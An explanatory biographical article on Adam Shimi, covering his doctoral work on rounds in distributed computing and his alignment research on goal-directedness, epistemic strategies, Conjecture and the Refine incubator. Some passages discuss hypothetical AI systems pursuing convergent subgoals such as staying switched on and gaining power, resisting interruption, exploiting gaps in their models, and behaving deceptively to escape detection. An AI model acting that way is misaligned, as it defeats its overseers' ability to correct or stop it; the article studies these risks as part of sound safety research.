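# Adam Shimi: from distributed computing to alignment research, Conjecture and The Compendium

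## Career outline and doctoral work on distributed computing

Adam Shimi is a computer scientist who trained in France, took a doctorate in distributed computing (the study of how separate machines or programs solve a problem together by communicating) and then moved into AI alignment research. He defended his thesis, *On the Power of Rounds* (2020), in Toulouse on 14 December 2020. By then he had been working for some months with Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund May 2021 Grant Recommendations* (2021). The fund, which makes grants within the effective altruism movement, awarded him $60,000 for a year of independent alignment research, according to its *May 2021* (2021) list of grants. In 2022 he ran Refine, a research incubator, at Conjecture, a London AI company founded by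 Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour. In 2024 he co-wrote The Compendium, a long argument that the race to build artificial general intelligence risks human extinction. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns and drafts legislation to reduce the risks of AI, lists him as a policy researcher on its undated team page, *About Us*.

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. This is difficult partly because nobody has an exact specification of "answer this question well" or "do not manipulate people". Developers therefore train systems on stand-ins such as examples and ratings, and a system can score well on these while pursuing something else.

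Much of the discussion in alignment research takes place outside journals. Most of Shimi's alignment work appeared on the Alignment Forum, a public website linked to the discussion site LessWrong. Researchers post essays and results on the forum and answer one another in the comments.

Shimi's doctoral thesis is in distributed computing, an older and more mathematical field than alignment research. Shimi wrote it at IRIT, a computer science laboratory in Toulouse, for the Institut National Polytechnique de Toulouse, with Philippe Quéinnec and Aurélie Hurault as supervisors.

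### Many models and no ranking

Distributed computing has no counterpart to the Turing machine, which theorists can use to define "computable" for a single machine because the other models of such computation turn out to be equivalent to it or weaker. Models of distributed computing differ in whether messages have a maximum delay, how many processes (the participating programs) may crash, whether processes communicate by messages or shared memory, and which events count as a single step. Often neither of two models is stronger than the other. Shimi counted at least 15 models in the proceedings of one conference, PODC 2020, and called the collection "more of a menagerie than a taxonomy". In *Characterization and Derivation of Heard-Of Predicates for Asynchronous Message-Passing Models*, Shimi, Hurault and Queinnec (2021) explain that this variety makes it hard to compare results across models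 or extend them from one model to another, and that anyone who wants to verify an algorithm formally must first formalize its model.

Shimi proposed to bring order through rounds. In round r, a process sends everyone a message labelled r, waits for some of the other messages labelled r, computes its new state and moves on to round r + 1. The defining rule is that a process uses only messages from its current round. It stores messages that arrive early until their round comes and discards those that arrive late. Rounds don't require synchrony, meaning known limits on message delay and processes that run in step, though people often assume they do. For example, Paxos, a standard method for keeping copies of a database consistent, uses rounds in which processes wait for messages from a majority rather than for a set time.

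The Heard-Of model, which Bernadette Charron-Bost and André Schiper introduced, leaves out nearly everything about a system except its rounds. Charron-Bost was later one of the two reviewers of Shimi's thesis. For each round r and each process p, the model records a set h(r, p), the processes whose round-r message p received before leaving round r. The full record h, over all rounds and processes, is called a heard-of collection, and a heard-of predicate is the set of collections that a given system allows. A crash, a slow link and a lost message all appear in this record in the same way, as a process missing from a set.

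Predicates can then be compared by set inclusion. If every collection in predicate HO₁ also belongs to HO₂, an algorithm that works under HO₂ also works under HO₁. Shimi also lists the model's limits. In a radio network, for example, signals from two neighbours that transmit at once can cancel each other out, so what a process hears depends on what the algorithm makes the others do. A heard-of predicate cannot express this because it fixes who can hear whom independently of the algorithm.

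### Four processes and one crash

To use the model, a researcher has to know which predicate matches a given system. This is easy when there is a maximum message delay, because each process can wait that long and then change round. Without a maximum delay, a process has no obvious time to stop waiting.

Four processes, A, B, C and D, communicate over a network with no bound on message delay, and at most one of them may crash. In each round, every process sends its message to all four, including itself. How many messages should a process collect before it moves to the next round?

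Suppose it waits for all four. If D crashes before sending anything in round 5, then A, B and C each have three round-5 messages and wait forever for the fourth, so a single crash stops the system permanently. They cannot safely stop waiting, because with unbounded delay they cannot tell a crashed D from a slow one.

If each process instead waits for two messages, none of them blocks, because at least three processes keep running and their messages all eventually arrive. But a third message was certain to come, and a process that moves on after two discards it when it arrives late. In a single round, A and B may hear only from A and B, while C and D hear only from C and D, so the two halves of the system continue with no information in common.

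Waiting for three avoids both problems. Three messages always arrive, and any two groups of three drawn from four processes share at least two members, so the system cannot split into halves that never hear from each other. The predicate is "each process hears from at least three in every round", or |h(r, p)| ≥ 3 for all r and p. Each process then has five possible heard-of sets (four groups of three, plus the full set), which gives 5⁴ = 625 possible patterns per round for the whole system. Waiting for two allows 11⁴ = 14,641. An algorithm has to give the right answer under every possible pattern, so having fewer patterns makes the problem easier to solve.

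Shimi proved that no rule can do better, even one that takes into account which messages arrived in earlier rounds. Suppose a rule keeps A in round 5 although A holds every message from rounds 1 to 4 and the round-5 messages of A, B and C. If D crashes just before sending in round 5, then A, B and C all end up with exactly these messages. The rule depends only on the messages a process holds, so it keeps all three in round 5 forever. Any rule that never blocks must therefore release a process that holds three messages, so it cannot guarantee more than three.

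For n processes and at most F crashes, the number is n − F. Researchers already used this rule, and Charron-Bost and Schiper had given the matching predicate. Shimi defined what makes a rule the best one and proved that this rule meets the definition.

### Deriving predicates from rules

The first of the three technical chapters that follow the thesis's definitions extends this argument to other systems. Shimi defines a strategy as a rule for when a process moves to the next round. A strategy is valid if no process ever gets stuck under it, and one strategy dominates another if the second can produce every heard-of collection that the first can. If a system has a dominating strategy, the predicate to use for that system is the one the strategy generates.

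To state this formally, he introduced the delivered predicate, which describes the system before any strategy is applied. It records which messages arrive, whether on time or late. In the four-process system, each process receives at least three messages from every round. If any process never receives D's message from a given round, then D has crashed and no process receives anything from D in later rounds. The heard-of predicate keeps only the guarantee of at least three messages, because a missing message may only be late.

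An oblivious strategy uses only the messages of the current round. Shimi showed how to build the best oblivious strategy for any delivered predicate. It lets a process move to the next round exactly when the set of senders it has heard from could be the complete set it will ever hear from in some round. A strategy that makes a process keep waiting with one of these sets will block in some execution, while one that also lets it move on with other sets loses information without any benefit. He also found a condition under which no strategy of any kind does better. Roughly, if one process can be left with a given set of messages, then all processes can be left with that set at once, after a series of rounds in which every message arrives. This is why the three survivors in the crash example got stuck together.

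Conservative strategies also take into account the round number and the messages of earlier rounds. This helps when, for instance, the one possible crash cannot happen before round 10. A conservative strategy can then wait for all four messages through round 9 and for only three afterwards, while an oblivious one can never wait for more than three. Shimi proved similar results for conservative strategies, but he could in general calculate only an outer bound on their heard-of predicate, whereas he could calculate the exact predicate for oblivious ones.

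Some systems need rules that use messages from the future, meaning messages from processes that are already a round ahead. Suppose four processes never crash and the network loses at most one message in the entire run. If each process waits for only three messages before changing round, all four may miss a message in the same round. Under Shimi's better rule, a process changes round when it has four messages from the current round, or three from the current round and three from the next. If a message to one process is lost, the other three receive all of theirs, move ahead and send it their next messages, which let it change round too. At most one message per round is then missing when the processes change round. Shimi conjectured that this rule is the best possible but could not prove it, because the proof technique of making every process get stuck in the same state no longer works.

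A related paper, *Derivation of Heard-Of Predicates From Elementary Behavioral Patterns* (Shimi, Hurault and Quéinnec, 2020), defines operations for building complicated systems out of simple ones. Union allows either behaviour to occur, combination adds the message losses of both, succession runs one behaviour and then the other, and repetition does this forever. For example, a system in which one process crashes and later restarts is the one-crash system followed by the system in which every message arrives. Under mild conditions on the parts, the best oblivious or conservative strategy for the whole system follows from the best strategies for the parts.

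The first version of the chapter described processes as players in a game against a hostile environment, and needed a lot of formal machinery to prove simple facts. Shimi credits negative but useful reviews at a 2018 conference with leading him to delivered predicates. He also originally hoped to prove that every system has a dominating strategy, but gave that up because of the messages from the future.

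### Failure detectors and k-set agreement

The next chapter addresses a worry that might keep researchers from using the Heard-Of model at all, namely that a problem solvable with a failure detector might not be solvable in the model. Failure detectors, which Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg introduced, are the usual way to reason about crashes in systems without time limits. A failure detector is a hypothetical device that gives each process a list of processes suspected of having crashed, and detectors vary in how reliable these lists are. The Heard-Of model looks more demanding because it discards late messages and, since it treats no process as crashed, requires every process to give an answer.

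Shimi proved that each failure detector in the Chandra–Toueg hierarchy has a matching heard-of predicate that makes the same problems solvable. His proofs work by simulation, running an algorithm for one model on top of the other. The perfect detector, which eventually reports every crash and never reports a running process as crashed, matches a predicate that nobody had used before. Under this predicate, every process hears from at least one process in each round, and if some process fails to hear from p in round r, no process hears from p from round r + 2 onwards. The gap is two rounds because processes that wait for each other can be one round apart. A process in round r may therefore learn of the crash of a process that had already sent some messages in round r + 1.

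The equivalence depends on what counts as solving a problem. In the main proofs, only the "strongly correct" processes must reach a decision, roughly those whose information keeps reaching every other process. Shimi acknowledges that a critic could call this sidestepping the issue, and he gives further conditions under which every process can decide. The work also relies heavily on earlier equivalences that Michel Raynal and Julien Stainer proved for synchronous rounds. Full synchrony remains strictly stronger than the Heard-Of model, because a synchronous process can infer that a message that hasn't arrived on time never will. The only known problem that exploits this difference is artificial, and Shimi conjectures that the right properties of rounds are enough for practical problems.

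The last technical chapter covers what processes can compute under a given predicate, using k-set agreement as the test problem. Each process starts with a value and must choose one of the starting values, so that the group ends up with at most k different choices. With k = 1 this is consensus, where all must agree. An upper bound shows that some algorithm achieves a certain k, and a lower bound shows that no algorithm can achieve a k smaller than the bound.

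Suppose each process in the four-process system chooses the smallest value it hears in one round. It misses at most one of the four values, so its choice is the smallest or the second smallest overall, and the group ends with at most two values. The processes cannot do better than k = 2, because Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in the 1980s that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee consensus on a single value without a bound on delay if even one process may crash.

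Shimi and Armando Castañeda presented general bounds of this sort at PODC 2020. They proved upper and lower bounds on one and several rounds for a family of predicates called closed-above. The upper bounds for one round start from elementary arguments, while the lower bounds use combinatorial topology. In this approach, each possible state of a process is a point, and points that can occur together in one run form an edge, a triangle or a higher-dimensional counterpart. Together, all possible inputs form one shape and all permitted outputs form another. An algorithm corresponds to a map between the two shapes that respects the rules of the problem, so proving that no such map exists proves that no algorithm exists. Rounds suit this method because one round transforms the shape in a fixed way and later rounds repeat the transformation.

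The bibliography *Adam Shimi* lists seven publications dated 2017 to 2021, including the k-set agreement paper, the thesis, and "The Splendors and Miseries of Rounds", a 2019 article in SIGACT News that supplied much of the thesis's introduction.

### Knowledge without experiments

That introduction opens with philosophy, which is unusual for a thesis in this field. Shimi argues that a field rests on its intuitions as much as on its theorems, and that the most important intuitions concern "the type of knowledge produced by the field and how it is produced". Physics and biology explain phenomena with models whose predictions experiments can refute, as in Karl Popper's account of science. Computation is an abstraction rather than a phenomenon of this kind. Many different physical processes can realise it, much as the same story can exist in ink, braille or speech, and it is defined by a series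 of exact steps that leave no room for interpretation. On this view, computer science finds out what people can know or do with formal guarantees.

In distributed computing, exact procedures have to interact through an inexact world. Each model handles this uncertainty by adopting axioms about what processes can learn about one another, and the theorems follow from those axioms. Comparison with real systems does not settle where the axioms should come from or what makes one set better than another. The asynchronous model allows unbounded delays, which no real network truly has, yet it has been among the most fruitful in the field. Shimi judges a model as mathematicians judge a theory, by the wealth of results it yields and by how well it isolates the properties that matter for solving problems.

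Although a model could yield many theorems without describing any real system, Shimi argues that even unrealistic models provide information about realistic ones. A problem that has no solution in a model that assumes too much has none in any weaker model, and an algorithm that works in a model that assumes too little keeps working when conditions improve. Applying these results requires knowing how the real system compares with the model, and the thesis has no proof of that relationship. Deriving a heard-of predicate from a delivered predicate is purely mathematical, but the delivered predicate has to come from a description that mixes English with formulas. Even in the crash example, Shimi could offer only an informal argument that the predicate matches the description.

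## Independent alignment research on a grant

Shimi was writing about alignment by June 2020, six months before he defended his thesis. He had joined Joe Collman, Michele Campolo and Sabrina Tang to study goal-directedness, roughly the property of trying to accomplish a goal. The group posted its first ideas on the Alignment Forum under the title *Toying With Goal-Directedness* (2020). These posts were deliberately unpolished, and each gave its author's opinion rather than the group's.

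Shimi applied for his grant from the Long-Term Future Fund to help him move from theoretical computer science to AI research. Adam Gleave, one of the fund's managers, wrote the assessment. Hubinger, who was already working with Shimi, was a guest manager in that round and took no part in the vote or the final discussion.

Gleave particularly liked a literature review on goal-directedness that Shimi had written with Campolo and Collman. It was a good example of distillation, work that organizes and explains what others have found, which universities and AI companies seldom reward. Gleave wasn't sure that such a small field needed much distillation yet, but expected the need to grow. Shimi also planned to formalize goal-directedness, and Gleave thought his theoretical training suited him to the task. Gleave doubted that anyone would find a formal definition everybody accepted, but expected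 that trying to find one would expose hidden assumptions.

Gleave set a fairly high bar for long independent projects, because few people work well in isolation. Shimi's doctorate counted in his favour, as did about an hour a week of informal mentoring from Hubinger. Shimi also wanted to work at a research organization eventually but had struggled to find a job during the pandemic, so the grant would support him while he looked.

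Gleave's main worry was that Shimi's work in distributed computing had only six citations. But the papers had appeared at reasonable conferences, including one at PODC, which Gleave understood to be among the best in the field. The PODC paper was also less than a year old, so the citation count was weak evidence. Gleave did not know the field well enough to judge the papers and relied mostly on Shimi's recent alignment posts.

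### Goals in arguments about AI risk

Many arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe start with developers giving a system a slightly wrong objective, which it then pursues. Whatever the objective is, the system will usually achieve it better if it stays switched on and controls more resources. Researchers call staying on and gaining resources convergent subgoals because most final goals lead to them. In *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness*, Shimi notes that without convergent subgoals, even an AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) would let people shut it down.

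Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had questioned whether advanced AI must pursue goals and had outlined alternatives. Shah relied on an intuitive sense of "goal-directedness" and did not define it. Without a clearer definition, researchers could not tell whether a proposed alternative was less goal-directed, or whether that would make it safer.

Shimi described the work he wanted to do as deconfusion, a term from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness* (2020), he explains it as making a concept clear enough for people to discuss it coherently. He quotes the institute's Nate Soares, who describes deconfusion as being able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". A mathematical definition would provide this clarity, but a breakdown into simpler informal parts or an agreed list of examples might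 be enough.

Shah had shown that a system with a goal can't be defined simply as one that maximizes a utility function, a rule that gives every possible history of the world a score. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function, so the definition excludes nothing. For example, a machine that only twitches maximizes the function that gives a score of 1 to the exact history in which it twitches as it does, and 0 to every other history.

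A reward function determines which behaviour training reinforces, but the trained system may end up pursuing something else, or may have nothing that could properly be called a goal.

"Optimizer" is a closer match, but the word has two meanings and neither fits. The first is a system that searches through options for the one that scores best. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Hubinger and four co-authors, uses this meaning to discuss training that produces a model which itself runs such a search, perhaps for an objective its developers did not intend. Shimi expected some dangerous systems to work without an explicit search or an explicit goal, and he hoped that goal-directedness would let the paper's arguments cover them too. The second meaning comes from the researcher Alex Flint, who defines an optimizing system as one that reliably pushes the world towards a small set of target states.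 A growing tree meets this definition although it hardly seems to pursue a goal, while a bad chess player is trying to win but fails the definition because it rarely reaches a won position.

### Five tests, a thermostat and a chess program

Shimi, Campolo and Collman reviewed work in alignment, philosophy and neuroscience, collected the intuitions that kept recurring, and turned them into five tests for any proposed definition. They didn't necessarily share every intuition, but they thought a definition should at least address each one.

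- Goals must be a narrower class than all utility functions, or something different in kind, such as goals stated in the system's own concepts.
- The more goal-directed a system is, the better an explanation in terms of its goal should predict its behaviour, compared with a mechanical explanation.
- A more goal-directed system should adapt better when its environment changes.
- It should also take longer-term consequences into account. This intuition comes almost entirely from alignment research. Neuroscientists and philosophers are content to call short-sighted behaviour goal-directed.
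- It needs only a minimal ability to reach its goal, but it should move towards the goal more efficiently as goal-directedness rises.

A thermostat might switch the heating on below 19°C and off above 21°C. Its apparent goal, a room at about 20°C, is simple enough to count as a goal. But "it wants the room at 20°C" predicts little that the switching rule doesn't, and the rule is just as short. The thermostat adapts to an open window by running the heating for longer, but if someone puts a candle next to the sensor, the heating stays off while the room gets cold. It also doesn't warm the house before a cold night. It scores low on most of the tests, but not zero.

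A chess program that searches several moves ahead scores much higher. Its code and the millions of positions it examines determine its next move, but no person could follow them. "It is trying to win" is a far shorter explanation, and it predicts that the program won't give away its queen for nothing, even in a position that has never occurred before. A weak program may lose nearly every game and still be trying to win, which fits the title of one of Shimi's early posts, *Focus: you are allowed to be bad at accomplishing your goals*. The program doesn't look beyond the end of the game.

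This way of comparing explanations comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. People can predict a system from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as an agent that acts rationally on beliefs and desires. Dennett calls the last the intentional stance, and holds that any system it predicts well really has beliefs and desires, even a thermostat. Shimi and his co-authors found that the idea did fairly well on their tests, but "predicts well" has no exact meaning. People also take the stance too readily. For example, users of ELIZA, a 1960s program that rephrased their words as questions, quickly became attached to it.

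One fix is to call a system goal-directed only when maximizing a utility function is the simplest good description of its behaviour. This excludes the twitching machine, because a utility function that lists every twitch is no simpler than a description of the mechanism. However, nobody had specified how to measure simplicity.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician working on alignment, had offered a completely formal definition. It applies to a policy, a rule that determines what a system does in each situation. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if some utility function U and some set of initial beliefs ζ exist for which every policy π′ that does as well or better satisfies

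K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g.

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object, and D measures how far the beliefs are from a standard starting point ζ₀. Suppose the utility function takes 800 bits and D is 200 bits. An intelligence of 500 then means that every policy that performs at least as well takes at least 1,500 bits to write down. For a fixed goal, a policy with higher intelligence in this sense achieves more, as the efficiency test requires. The definition doesn't refer to long-term consequences, and it doesn't guarantee that a more intelligent policy will be easier to explain. The review lists this definition and the utility version of Dennett's idea as the two most promising.

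### "I was wrong"

Shah thought the explainability test captured what people mean by goals, but he wanted a definition that would shed light on AI risk and doubted that one built on the test would reveal much. On this view, researchers should start from the arguments about risk and look for a definition that makes them work, and if none exists, the arguments are wrong. Responding to a similar criticism, Shimi said it looked extremely hard to show that no such definition exists. He preferred to make the common intuitions precise first and then see whether the arguments held. If they failed, he would take that as strong evidence against them in general.

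He later gave up this order of work. "In summary, I was wrong", he wrote, and thanked John Wentworth, another independent alignment researcher, for pressing him to start from applications. He had followed tangents without being able to tell whether they mattered, and had missed research directions that even a quick look at applications would have suggested.

Convergent subgoals are one such application. If they are the danger, every system that could have them should count as highly goal-directed, although not every highly goal-directed system needs to have them. The chess program, for example, is strongly directed at winning but does nothing to prevent anyone from switching it off, because its model of the world contains only the board.

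Another application concerns optimal policies, which researchers often use as a stand-in for an AI with a goal. Real systems are competent but not optimal. For example, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays extremely well but not perfectly. Studying a danger that appears only in perfect systems is probably a waste of time. If the danger also appears in competent systems, it may arrive long before researchers who are watching for perfection expect it. Shimi therefore wanted to replace optimality with goal-directedness plus some assumption of competence.

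He also revised an early post, *Goal-directedness is behavioral, not structural*, in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, where he called his ideas of the previous year "confused and confusing". He still thought the range of things a goal-directed system might do is what matters, because some of them are dangerous. But he stressed that researchers will probably have to look inside a system to predict its behavior. A commenter objected that a deceptive system could temporarily behave in any way. Shimi answered that it must eventually behave in a goal-directed way to achieve its goals. This helps somewhat in defining goal-directedness, but it helps an overseer much less, because the overseer has to recognize the system before then. Shimi admitted that he was not sure deception could be detected.

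Shimi and his colleagues did not reach a formal definition. He thought the main weakness of his position was that formalizing this range of behaviour might be impossible or impractical, but he was still convinced that some progress was possible. The Long-Term Future Fund also paid for another researcher to work on the problem under his supervision, according to the post *Goal-directedness*. When a retrospective was suggested, Shimi said he could probably write one after some rereading, and Wentworth then asked him what he had done right and wrong in his methods (*All of adamShimi's Comments + Replies*).

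Other researchers have since produced formal measures. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines one called maximum entropy goal-directedness and gives algorithms to compute it. The measure adapts a method for inferring a person's or machine's goals from behaviour, and it can score a system against one known utility function or a class of them. Someone has to choose that class, so the question of what counts as a goal is still open. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera note that the most rigorous definitions are hard to compute in realistic settings.

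### Problems that have not appeared yet

In October 2021 Shimi turned from this concept to the methods of the whole field in *On Solving Problems Before They Appear*. It opens with a disease that nobody has caught yet, so a researcher who has to cure it can't collect data on patients or try out drugs. Shimi thought alignment was in a similar position, since it concerned a problem nobody had seen, in a technology that did not exist yet.

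His next premise is that the usual ways of gaining knowledge could not yet be applied directly to human-level AI. Scientists build a model, derive a prediction and check it against the world. Engineers try a solution, watch it fail and improve it. AI researchers could experiment on existing models or toy problems, but they then needed a further argument that the results would carry over to much more capable systems. They might also get only one attempt with a system powerful enough to be dangerous.

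Shimi concluded that experiments in alignment research lose their usual guarantees and so have no automatic priority over other epistemic strategies, his term for ways of producing knowledge. He thought alignment researchers should use every strategy they can find, experiments included, along with those of philosophy and theoretical computer science, and say openly which one they are using. Otherwise, machine-learning researchers may assume that any experiment is relevant, outsiders may dismiss theoretical arguments because they look strange, and newcomers may learn the vocabulary without learning how to contribute.

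Shimi illustrated this with three well-known ideas in alignment, comparing each to a kind of reasoning from computer science. Alex Turner and colleagues had shown that in certain simplified environments, most variants of a goal favour convergent subgoals. Shimi compared this to work on the simplex algorithm, a method for solving optimization problems that is fast in practice but extremely slow on some inputs. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this by showing that the bad inputs are like thin spikes on a plain, so a small random change usually turns one into an easy input. Goals without convergent subgoals, which are the ones developers want, are also like thin spikes, in that they exist but are hard to hit. The comparison also suggests a way to attack the argument, since developers don't choose goals at random and could perhaps aim for the spikes, or choose from a smaller set of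 goals in which the spikes are wider.

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking what people want once someone optimizes it hard enough. Critics object that this assumes people have fixed "true values", when their values change. Shimi answered with an argument modelled on reductions, which theorists use to show that one problem is at least as hard as another. For example, a person who can't run five kilometres can't run a marathon. Likewise, if fixed values are already too hard to target, changing values should be too. He conceded that people dispute whether changing values are harder to target, but thought this was a better thing to argue about than whether true values exist.

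His last example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that a system of almost any level of competence could have almost any goal. Shimi compares it to proofs in complexity theory that certain techniques cannot by themselves settle whether P equals NP, the question whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Theorists use these results to quickly reject many attempted proofs. Shimi likewise uses Bostrom's thesis to filter out arguments that a sufficiently clever AI would adopt human values simply because it understood them. These comparisons clarify what each argument claims and where a critic should challenge it, but they add no new evidence that AI is dangerous.

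Adam Shai, an experimental neuroscientist, doubted that alignment research was so different from ordinary science. In a comment listed in *All of Adam Shai's Comments + Replies*, Shai wrote that neuroscientists have brains to study but don't really know what to look for in them or which experiment to run next, and that they too fumble around with philosophy, simple models and thought experiments. Shimi agreed completely that most sciences use many more strategies than the textbook one, but he replied that alignment lacked even the object of study and might be urgent. He compared it instead to trying to cure a human brain disease with access only to the brains of distant evolutionary ancestors. This leaves him with a much narrower claim, that alignment's evidence is further from its subject than neuroscience's. That distance shrinks as real systems become more like the ones researchers worry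 about.

Shimi was willing to borrow from almost any field, but he had little hope for formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets a specification. He had done his doctorate in a formal methods laboratory, but he thought nobody could write the specification for "does not manipulate us", let alone for "is aligned". Koen Holtman, who had used formal methods in his own safety research, replied under the essay that researchers could specify and prove one useful safety property at a time. Shimi thought even those properties were incredibly hard to specify.

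## Epistemology at Conjecture and the Refine incubator

Shimi's next job let him work on these questions of method with colleagues. Conjecture (2022) announced its launch on 8 April 2022 as a London startup that would do alignment research and sell products to help pay for it. The founders, Leahy, Black and Alfour, kept complete control. Their investors included former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman, Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. Most of the founders and early staff came from EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, or had been independent researchers like Shimi. Conjecture planned to host independent researchers who had outside funding, with Shimi as their manager, and to run an incubator for new ones. The day after the launch, Shimi opened a question-and-answer thread, *AMA Conjecture,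 A New Alignment Startup* (2022), in which Leahy gave most of the answers.

Shimi also led Conjecture's epistemology team, which in 2022 consisted of him, Lucas Teixeira and Daniel Clothiaux. Its purpose followed from his earlier essays on epistemic strategies. In *No One Size Fit All Epistemic Strategy*, Shimi argues that physicists have succeeded partly because their problems are unusually easy to investigate, so other fields shouldn't expect the same methods to work. He wanted to find out which strategies suit which circumstances and recommend the right ones to alignment researchers.

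### Six assumptions

In *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (2022), Shimi borrows a term that the sociologists Pierre Bourdieu, Jean-Claude Chamboredon and Jean-Claude Passeron had taken from Gaston Bachelard, a French philosopher of science. Epistemological vigilance is the habit of stating and questioning the assumptions behind one's concepts, models and experiments. For example, a sociologist without this habit might ask children to sort their games into three categories chosen in advance, then conclude from their answers that the categories are real. But the children had no way to give any other answer, so the result isn't evidence of how they think of their games.

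Shimi listed six assumptions that help scientists and engineers but that he thought could fail in alignment.

| Assumption | Where it helps | Why it may fail for powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Boundedness: the quantities involved have limits that people can estimate | A bridge designer can work out the heaviest likely load | Nobody knows a limit, short of the laws of physics, on how far an AI could change the world |
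| Direct access: researchers can experiment on the thing itself | Researchers can probe fluids, brains and chemicals | AGI did not exist in 2022 |
| Iteration: people can safely fail and try again | Apollo engineers tested parts and fixed them until they stopped breaking | The first serious failure could be a catastrophe |
| Relaxed ergodicity: averaging over what a system could do now predicts what it will do later | Physicists can predict the behaviour of gas in a box | A system that pursues a goal strongly makes improbable outcomes probable |
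| Closedness: researchers can study the problem in isolation | Physics experiments separate one effect from the rest | An AI could exploit whatever the model leaves out, as some hackers exploit a processor's power consumption |
| Newtonian response: an intervention has a straightforward effect | Structural engineers calculate the effect of forces | The system may reach the same result by another route, as a cancer can when a drug blocks only some of its signalling pathways |

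None of these difficulties is unique to alignment. Geologists cannot directly observe the past events they study, and people who try to prevent nuclear war cannot learn from repeated failures. Shimi had already encountered unbounded problems in distributed computing. He thought alignment was unusual because all six assumptions were in doubt at once and the difficulties made each other worse. For example, researchers could deal with the lack of direct access by waiting for AGI and then studying it, but only if their first mistakes with it were survivable.

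Shimi asked readers to notice when they were relying on an assumption and to argue for it, not to agree that every assumption fails. In an appendix, he gave the company's own, stronger position that each assumption would fail by default, so researchers must either do without it or find a way to make it true. He credited most of the points to earlier writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, and described his own contribution as stating the assumptions and bringing them together.

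### Optimization that nobody can stop

Shimi then tried to state what makes alignment hard without relying on any one story about how AI might go wrong. In a post for Conjecture, he described the problem as unbounded atomic optimization. He used "optimization" roughly as Flint did, to mean pushing the world towards a chosen set of states. "Unbounded" means that the amount of optimization is finite but has no known limit. "Atomic" is another term from distributed computing, where an atomic operation always appears to other processes as either not started or finished. Shimi used it for optimization that people cannot interrupt in practice, even if interrupting it is physically possible.

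One of Shimi's examples is the request "make me rich", which might be specified as a bank balance with ten digits. Many states of the world satisfy this, including some in which the customer is dead and some in which computers cover the Earth and still keep track of the account. A system with little power might just make good investments. But if the system must reach the target with near certainty and keep the balance from ever falling, gaining power becomes a convergent subgoal, for example to protect the account from anyone who might interfere. Shimi's definition describes the case in which developers know of no limit on the system's power and can't interrupt it. If they knew of a limit, they could build safeguards strong enough to contain the system, and if they could interrupt it, they could stop it when it began to do something they didn't want.

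He gave three reasons why people might be unable to interrupt such a system. It may act much faster than they can, they may not understand what it is doing, or stopping it may require an agreement among competitors who each gain by continuing. Only the first resembles the best-known story about AI risk, in which one system rapidly improves itself and overtakes everyone. Shimi was frustrated by people who dismissed the whole risk because they found that story implausible. He was also far from convinced that it would happen.

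Shimi argued that unbounded atomic optimization is at least as probable as any of the particular stories, because it covers all of them. This is logically correct, but it doesn't show that the probability is high. To support that claim, he cited general trends such as technological progress, the speed of computers and the difficulty of coordination. He also acknowledged that unbounded atomic optimization is not enough for a catastrophe, since the goal must also be one that leads to terrible results when a system pursues it hard enough.

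Shimi used the definition to answer Flint, who had asked how aligning an AI differs from aligning a company through incentives or a society through laws. Shimi replied that companies and societies change slowly enough for people to correct their mistakes, much as cathedral builders could see cracks appear over decades and repair them.

Someone who thinks alignment is easier could say the same of AI. If each generation of systems is only slightly more powerful than the last, developers may have time to adapt, and the optimization is no longer atomic. Shimi raised this objection himself and said his definition mostly assumes the problem is hard. He thought such hopes looked more like wishful thinking than arguments. But he did not show that the steps between generations would be large, so his definition is more useful for identifying the disagreement than for settling it.

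### Therapy for researchers

The epistemology team also looked for ways to help researchers directly. Its members interviewed John Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy, Evan Hubinger and other alignment researchers about what slowed them down. The interviewees most often mentioned running experiments, followed by formalizing intuitions, combining separate insights and proving theorems.

Shimi and his colleagues asked whether researchers needed to do these things at all, rather than how to help them do so faster, because scientists in the past had sometimes managed without one or another of them. The team used the term cached methodologies for ideas about how research should proceed that people no longer notice or question. For example, a researcher who believes that experiments are only for refuting hypotheses may never run one just to explore. The team proposed to bring these ideas to light in conversation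 and offer alternatives from the history of science, a process it called methodological therapy.

A commenter objected that every historical example the team gave used at least one of the four activities, so the examples could equally show that the activities matter. The objection weakens the case for looking elsewhere, though each activity may still be dispensable on its own. Shimi wrote that the team had "failed until now to make our theory of impact legible", even to itself. He expected that even partial answers would help researchers, and the team planned to try the method on Conjecture's interpretability researchers and the participants in Refine.

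In November 2022 Conjecture's leaders published *Conjecture*, a retrospective on the company's first eight months (Leahy, Black and colleagues, 2022). They credited the team with taking on questions that few others were studying, but concluded that its work had "mostly pointed at the hard problem rather than cut it". They also wrote that most of the company's other efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment.

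### The argument for Refine

Alongside this work, Shimi ran Refine, an incubator for conceptual alignment research. Such research studies what the alignment problem is and what could solve it, mainly through argument and theory. He explained the reasoning behind the incubator in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, published on 20 July 2022.

Shimi thought that no existing approach to alignment looked like a full solution. He also argued from the history of science that one genius seldom solves a problem that is hard to investigate. The answer usually comes from many people who approach the problem differently and each reveal part of the evidence. His six assumptions were meant to show that alignment was such a problem, so he concluded that the field needed more people working on it from very different angles.

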